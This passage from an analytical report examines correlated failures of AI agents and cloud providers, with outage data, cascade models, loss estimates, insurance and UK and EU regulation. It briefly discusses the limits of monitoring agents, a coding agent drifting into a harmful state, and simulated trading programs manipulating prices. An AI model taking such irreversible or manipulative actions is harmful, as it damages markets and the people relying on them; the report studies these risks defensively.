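| Amazon's Gulf sites, March 2026 | Drone strikes caused structural damage, fire and loss of power | Strikes hit or cut off sites in two countries | Renewed disruption on 23 March | Cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain |
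| Google Cloud London, October 2026 | Underground cable fault, then misconfigured power controls | Through services that used the affected site | About 6 hours | One of three zones; customers included HSBC, Lloyds and Royal Mail |

All five outages began as common-cause failures. The one clear cascade in the table, the overload at Amazon in October 2025, took place inside the supplier, as Microsoft's did a year later. No published account traces a failure from one customer to another through displaced work or a false record. The five outages are therefore evidence about c, the chance of a common shock, and about how many organisations such a shock stops, but they provide no value of λ between organisations.

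The durations aren't comparable either. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but each crashed computer stayed down until somebody repaired it, often by hand. A model that assumes customers recover as soon as the supplier does would badly underestimate how long this outage lasted. That assumption fits the cloud outages better, although backlogs and half-finished tasks can delay customers' recovery.

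Reach is the hardest column to use. A size distribution needs a single unit, but the companies report reach in computers, regions, zones or websites. None of the accounts includes the share of organisations whose agents stopped, which is the measure that matters for cascades. Researchers could estimate it by asking a fixed panel of organisations after every outage whether their agents had stopped.

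The strikes in the Gulf also contradict the assumption in many backup plans that two cloud regions fail independently. Amazon's regions in the UAE and Bahrain are in different countries, yet one conflict disrupted both. A customer who had measured ρ between them in peacetime would have found a value near zero. Amazon advised customers to move their work out of the Middle East, which is a better remedy than a second site in the same conflict. Backup power is the standard remedy for a cable fault like the one in London, but the power controls there didn't check the position of a breaker correctly. A failover that nobody has tested under realistic conditions can fail in a similar way.

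### When a map of links misleads

Some engineers doubt that network models predict failures. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested this on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test grid. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, at random or by a rule such as starting with the nodes that had the most links or the most power. They then calculated two measures from the map of links alone and compared them with the blackout in a simulation that also calculates power flows and line overloads.

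Connectivity loss, one of the map-based measures, is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. It accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in blackout size over all the simulations (a correlation of 0.48), but only 4 per cent for random failures (0.21). Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of the connections caused very large blackouts. The nodes to protect also depended on the measure, because attacks on the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, while attacks on the nodes that carried the most power did the most damage in the flow simulation. Removing ten of those high-power nodes blacked out 72 per cent of the load on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes.

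Real power outages also spread beyond neighbouring lines. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) used utility records to examine where each new generation of a cascade occurred. In 23 per cent of cases the same line failed again, in 17 per cent a neighbouring line failed, and in 60 per cent the failure was further away. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles. Models in which failures pass only between neighbours can't reproduce this pattern.

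How far the criticism applies to agents depends on what a link represents. On a power grid, a link is a wire, and losing one may overload a line two states away while leaving its neighbours unharmed. In a dependency network, a link means that one party can't work without another. If the retailer's agent has no alternative to provider A, it stops when A stops, and no calculation of flows is needed. The share of organisations lost through critical links, L(j), is therefore a sound measure for common-cause failures if the links are correct.

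The criticism applies fully to overload. A map shows that A's customers have backups with B, but not how much work will move or whether B can carry it. In the example of forty backups, the same contracts left from 30 to 67.5 organisations' worth of work running, depending on how B handled the excess. Hines and colleagues did find that averages over many simulations were roughly similar for all the measures, and that attacks on important nodes were worse than random failures by every measure. Their benchmark was also a simulation, not a set of real blackouts. A map is therefore a reasonable first guide to which suppliers deserve a closer look, but a poor basis for numerical estimates.

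### Few large events in a changing market

Large outages are rare, so a single one can change an estimate. The blackout data discussed earlier have 59 events in the tail and an exponent of 2.3. Adding the blackout of August 2003 lowers the exponent to 2.2 and shortens the expected interval between blackouts of that size from about 110 years to about 70. The record of large AI outages is closer to ten events than to 59. If the blackout tail had held only ten events, adding the 2003 blackout would have lowered the exponent to 1.9. The estimated chance that an event in the tail is that large would have risen sixfold, and the fitted average would have become infinite.

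One approach is to learn from small failures, which are plentiful. Dobson's method estimates λ mostly from short cascades that never caused a blackout. It assumes that large cascades are small ones that happened to continue. The utility's data support that assumption up to a point, because one formula fits cascades of all lengths. The assumption would fail if the largest outages had different causes from the small ones, such as a drone strike or a defect that appears only under extreme load.

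Rapid change is a more serious problem for AI services than for power grids. Dobson and Carreras could pool ten years of data because the grid changed slowly. Chu and colleagues' data end in August 2024 and already show the availability of Anthropic's services declining after April of that year, possibly because demand had surged. Since then the number of users, the number of agents and the clouds the providers run on have all changed, so the older data come from a different system, and there are few recent data to replace them.

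Past outage records may stay useful longer for some quantities than for others. A provider's failure rate can change within a quarter, but the ratio of long to short outages, or the number of retries per failed request, may be steadier because it depends on how engineers build and repair software. Researchers could test this guess with the registry compiled by Wu. In the meantime, modellers can give more weight to recent months and report results for a range of values instead of a single one.

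### Predicting outages held back from the fit

The strictest test of a model is to fit it to some of the outages and predict the rest. Most published tests of cascade models don't do this. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, estimated λ from nine years of outages on about 200 lines, then predicted the distribution of cascade sizes from λ and the number of initial failures. Dobson and Carreras did the same for their larger record, with a λ that varied by generation. Their prediction matched well, but they compared it with the same cascades they had used to estimate λ. Such a match shows that a branching process can describe the data, not that it can predict other outages. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure*, used simulated outages, where the process is known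 and stays the same.

The branching process predicts how many lines will fail after five initial outages, but not which ones. An insurer could use such a forecast, but even an accurate one would not help an organisation choose between two backups.

Ookla's counts of days with heavy complaints about AI services allow a crude test of the simplest model, a constant failure rate. Fitted to the first quarter of 2025, the model predicts about 6 such days a year later, but there were 51. Random variation around an average of 6 would almost never produce that many, so the model fails. The counts can't show whether the services became less reliable or only more popular.

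No published model of cascades among agents has predicted an outage that was left out of the data used to fit it. Nagaraj and Lee, whose model is the most developed, leave calibration with data from deployed agents and markets to others. Existing records allow a fair test of at least part of the problem. A researcher could fit failure rates, durations and ρ to the registry's incidents up to the end of 2025, publish predictions for 2026, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule such as "the same as last quarter". To test λ or headroom, two providers would have to share their traffic logs for the hours around an outage. The model would have to predict how much extra traffic the second provider receives when the first fails, and whether the second stays up.

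## How large the losses could be and who has reason to prevent them

Without a calibrated model, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a very large failure. Analysts can still identify the conditions that would make a shared failure catastrophic and check how far each one holds.

Hacker and colleagues name four features of systemic harm: large scale, damage to institutions beyond the sum of individual losses, potential irreversibility, and connections that let harm spread unpredictably. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 caused large-scale harm, but companies repaired the crashed computers and resumed work.

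### How an outage could become a catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe needs four things to be true together. Essential work runs on agents, many organisations lose their agents at once, the interruption outlasts their reserves, and people can no longer do the work by hand. A rough formula shows how these combine:

Loss = V × L × (1 − h) × (D − R)

V is the daily value of the work that needs agents, L is the share of that work that stops, and h is the share of the stopped work that people can take over. D is the length of the interruption in days, and R is the number of days that customers can wait and stock and cash can last. If D is less than R, work is late but little is lost.

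In the running example, suppose that each of the 100 organisations has agents doing £1 million of work a day, that people can take over 20 per cent of it, and that every organisation can wait one day without loss. If an outage at cloud X stops the agents at 60 organisations for half a day, the loss is close to zero. A five-day outage would cost £192 million and a ten-day outage £432 million.

Some of the best evidence on how much essential work agents do comes from British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80 per cent had deployed agents and 46 per cent had agents that carry out actions within set rules, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year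 to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. In an outage in late 2026, most of these firms would therefore lose advice and coding help, but payments would continue. Finance is closely regulated, so other industries may have gone further.

Firms also rely more than before on outside suppliers for their most important AI systems. In the same survey, third parties supplied 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024 (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). But firms gave that rating to only 7 per cent of their AI systems, so highly material systems from third parties made up about 4 per cent of the total.

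Trout and colleagues argue that a fault at one provider need not stop every application built on it, because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup ready at another provider. They cite no survey for the claim about backups, and a backup may run on the same cloud as the provider it replaces. In the UK survey, three companies accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

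**Reserves.** Past outages are evidence against this premise, because most of the incidents that Chu and colleagues studied ended within hours. A refund desk can wait that long, but an emergency ward can't. Outages can last longer when each customer has to repair its own machines, as after the CrowdStrike update, or when a supplier withdraws altogether.

There is little evidence on whether people who use AI lose the skill to work by hand, but some comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After they began using AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part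 of the drop.

There may also be too few skilled staff. If a retailer keeps enough people to process a fifth of its refunds, a five-day outage leaves four days' worth of refunds undone. Agents with 25 per cent spare capacity would need another 16 days to clear the backlog.

As firms depend more on agents, their staff probably lose manual skill because they stop practising the work that agents do. If the amount of work done by agents doubles and the share that people can take over falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the loss from the same outage quadruples. This combined effect is a better reason for concern than current use, which is too low in the surveyed firms for an outage of agents alone to stop the financial system.

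### When the agents keep running

A shared failure can also do lasting harm without any outage. If many agents with the authority to act have the same flaw or read the same misleading information, they may all take the same harmful action, such as selling an asset or sending money that nobody can get back. This can happen even if people still have the skills to do the work manually.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this case in November 2026 and warned that agents that respond to similar information, or to each other, could amplify market swings and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

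Nagaraj and Lee show why monitoring may not help. If an irreversible event strikes without warning at an average rate Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of once a century, the probability is about 10 per cent over ten years. The formula does not include monitoring. In the simulations, adding monitors, making them more sensitive or giving them more power to intervene changed the probability by at most 0.004. Only measures that lower Λ, such as removing an agent's permission to take the action, help.

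Monitoring can work against harm that builds up gradually if detection and reaction together take less time than the harm does. In one illustrative case, a coding agent takes 100 seconds to drift into a harmful state. The monitor succeeds because it detects the drift in about 46 seconds and reacts in half a second.

Companies can also make some irreversible actions reversible. A bank that holds large payments for an hour before they become final gives people time to stop a wrong one, although the delay would be unacceptable for some payments.

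Firms currently limit this risk mainly by withholding authority from AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The article also mentions a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by reacting to each other's trades. The limits on authority are voluntary, and firms could relax them if a competitor profited from doing so.

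### What the estimates count

Published loss figures range from billions to trillions of dollars, partly because they count different things.

Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that CrowdStrike's update directly cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 per cent, which would leave at least $4.3 billion uninsured. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the worldwide loss on stand-alone cyber policies at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

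The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published scenarios of larger events. For *Cloud Down* (2018), Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide simulated a three-to-six-day outage at one of the three largest cloud providers in the United States. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system. They estimated that it would reduce world output over five years by $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three levels of severity.

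| Event | Estimate by | What it counts | Total | Insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Parametrix | Direct losses of the Fortune 500 except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| Large cloud down for 3–6 days (scenario) | Lloyd's and AIR | Losses of US businesses | $6.9–14.7 billion | $1.5–2.8 billion |
| Attack on a payments system (scenario) | Lloyd's and Cambridge | World output over five years | $3.5 trillion | not given |
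| AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage (scenario) | Trout and colleagues | US output over five years | several trillion dollars | not given |

The $3.5 trillion is less than 1 per cent of world output over five years. The figure is also for an attack on payments, so it can't be used as the cost of losing a model provider.

The last row depends on what happens after the disaster. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to withdraw cover, companies to stop adopting AI, regulators to react and investors to pull out. They cite as a precedent the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which a lack of insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

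That precedent supports a much smaller multiplier. By their own figures, in 2026 dollars, the attacks cost about $150 billion, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. The total was 2.7 times the direct damage. At that ratio, $100 billion in direct damage would produce a total loss of $270 billion, while a loss of several trillion would require a ratio of at least 20. Trout and colleagues argue that AI is a worse case because so much investment and stock market value now depends on it. If they are right, most of the loss would come from a collapse in confidence, and the number of agents that stopped would be a poor guide to the size of the loss.

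None of these estimates starts from a count of organisations whose agents stop.

### Interruptions longer than an outage

A provider may retire a model, a government may forbid its use, or a contract may end. Every user of the model then has to replace it at about the same time, and waiting doesn't help.

A company's losses depend on how much notice it gets. If it needs w days to move its agents to another model and test them, and gets n days' notice, its agents are down for w − n days, or not at all if n is larger. A company that needs 90 days and gets 60 has no working agents for 30 days. A company with a tested backup loses almost nothing, even without notice, if the backup has enough capacity.

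Spare capacity may be short for a long time. If provider A in the running example closed permanently and the other providers had 25 per cent headroom, 25 of A's 40 customers would have to wait for new capacity. The wait would be shorter if A's data centres survived and its rivals could rent them, which would be possible after a legal ban but not after a war.

Retiring a model can also cause trouble even if nobody's work stops. Trout and colleagues point out that many businesses' risks may shift at once when a widely used model disappears. If a thousand retailers moved their refund agents to the same successor in one week, any new weakness in that model would reach all of them before anyone had much experience with it.

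The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how a legal bar works. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out.

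Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. In a March statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the formal designation was narrower. It applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Ramp's payment data for October show that commercial use continued.

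The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, after a California court had found a parallel designation under another law unconstitutional. The case is evidence that a government can remove a provider from one group of users for reasons unrelated to reliability, but it is weak evidence about a sudden, general withdrawal because the bar was partial and came with notice.

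### Why organisations prevent too little

A supplier pays to prevent an outage, but its customers get much of the benefit. Suppose a one-day outage costs provider A £1 million in refunds and lost sales, and costs each of its 40 customers £100,000. A repair that would prevent one such day a year costs £2 million a year. The repair would save £5 million in total, but A would save only £1 million of that, so it has no reason to buy it. The customers could jointly pay the difference, but each would rather let the others pay.

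The same problem arises when faults pass between companies. At a propagation rate λ below 1, an outbreak reaches 1/(1 − λ) companies on average, so if they all lose the same amount, the company where it began bears a fraction 1 − λ of the harm. That is half when λ is 0.5 and a fifth when λ is 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee derive a more general result, that firms deciding separately underinvest in prevention in proportion to how far the harm spreads.

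Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied banks that choose how to divide their money among the same few assets. Each bank is safest if it diversifies widely, but if all banks do so, they hold nearly the same assets and tend to fail together.

A small example with suppliers works the same way. Two retailers can each use provider A, provider B or an even split. Each year, a provider's failures cost a retailer that relies entirely on it £10 million with probability 1 per cent, £6 million with probability 10 per cent, and otherwise nothing. The two providers' failures are independent. A retailer that splits its work bears half the loss from each provider. Either retailer goes bankrupt if it loses more than £7 million.

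| Arrangement | Chance that a given retailer fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One uses A, the other uses B | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both split their work evenly | 0.21% | 0.21% |

Splitting cuts each retailer's risk of bankruptcy by a factor of almost five, but makes a double bankruptcy 21 times as likely. In this example, splitting is better for society unless a double bankruptcy does more than about ten times as much harm as a single one. That surely isn't the case for two lamp shops, but it might be for two banks that clear most of a country's payments.

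### What insurers do

Shared suppliers limit how much cover an insurer can safely sell. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies for up to £20 million each, and 60 per cent of them depend on cloud provider X. A failure of X could cost the insurer £6 billion. If it can afford to lose only £1.2 billion in a single event, it has to cut the limit to £4 million per company, cover fewer customers of X, or buy reinsurance. This cap on losses from one event is called an accumulation limit, and to apply it the insurer must know which suppliers its policyholders depend on.

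Most insurers don't yet have such a map for AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Policies written for AI typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclude large outages at model providers. Trout and colleagues judge the accumulated risk to be low or manageable for now, partly because engineers replace so much of the technology every few months that hidden flaws have little time to build up.

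Exclusions protect insurers but also remove their reason to prevent the excluded failures. The loss then falls on the customer, who has the least influence over the provider. An exclusion is also hard to apply without logs showing whether the provider or the customer's own agent was at fault.

For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a structure like the one the United States uses for nuclear accidents. Insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government acts as the backstop for losses beyond that. If AI developers jointly covered losses in the same way, each would lose money when another failed, so each would have a reason to inspect the others.

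### What supervisors do

British law lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms as critical third parties. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four, units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which are designated from 13 July 2026. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, demand information from them and assess their resilience.

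On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine companies on the list. The regulators therefore oversee some of the clouds that the models run on, but have no such powers over the two largest model sellers. The regime covers only services that matter to the whole financial sector, sets no limit on market share, and leaves banks responsible for their own suppliers.

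That responsibility is hard to meet with the information firms have. In the UK survey, 24 per cent of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 per cent for those they build. 81 per cent of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of waiting to see what happens, a description Breeden (2026) rejected on the Bank of England's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In a useful version, the Bank would ask every bank what it would do if a named provider stopped for a week, then combine the answers. This would show if, for example, 30 banks planned to move to the same backup,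 a problem that their individual answers would not reveal. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank concluded that agents are deepening connections across finance through common technologies and providers.

The European Union began earlier, with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers. Its 19 companies include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, issue recommendations and fine those that don't cooperate. DORA also requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. For finance, these registers are the closest thing to a map of which companies depend on which.

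The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss a smaller model that critical infrastructure depends on and include a larger one that few organisations use. Counting the critical systems that depend on a model would better reflect the risk of common-cause failures, but regulators would need the data to do so.

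In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators of the major economies, named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a vulnerability. In 2025, it proposed indicators for tracking that reliance. The board can recommend measures but can't impose them.

### The case against concentration limits

Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to limit shared dependence before a failure occurs. The most direct way would be to cap the share of organisations that may rely on one provider.

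A cap can raise average losses by moving customers to less reliable providers. Suppose that in the running example providers A and B stop for one day a year, and C and D for two. If they serve 40, 30, 20 and 10 organisations respectively, outages cause 130 lost organisation-days a year. Capping each provider at 25 organisations raises this to 150, but reduces the largest loss from one provider's failure from 40 organisations to 25. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for 40 organisations to lose service at once than for 25.

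The cap may also fail to reduce the risk from services that providers share. If a weaker cap moves 15 of A's customers to C, which also rents from cloud X, a failure of X still stops 60 organisations. Regulators would have to cap clouds, identity services and software libraries as well, and they don't have the data to do so. A cap would also force a reliable provider that had reached it to turn away new customers, even a hospital with no good alternative.

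The trade body techUK prefers to let firms choose their suppliers and keep control over how they use them. In Wraight's summary, it argues that British finance can be independent without owning its technology. techUK represents technology companies, which have an interest in this argument, but firms can reduce some risks without a cap. For example, Form3, one of the suppliers the Treasury designated in November, runs its payment services on several clouds at once.

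Instead of capping providers' market shares, regulators could require each bank to show that it can move essential work to another provider within a fixed time. The supervisor would check that the banks' plans don't all rely on the same spare capacity. This would deal with outages better than a cap, because banks could keep using the most reliable provider the rest of the time. It would not help when agents keep running and all take the same irreversible action. The case for a cap is stronger there, but removing the agents' permission to take that action would be simpler and would work whichever model they use.
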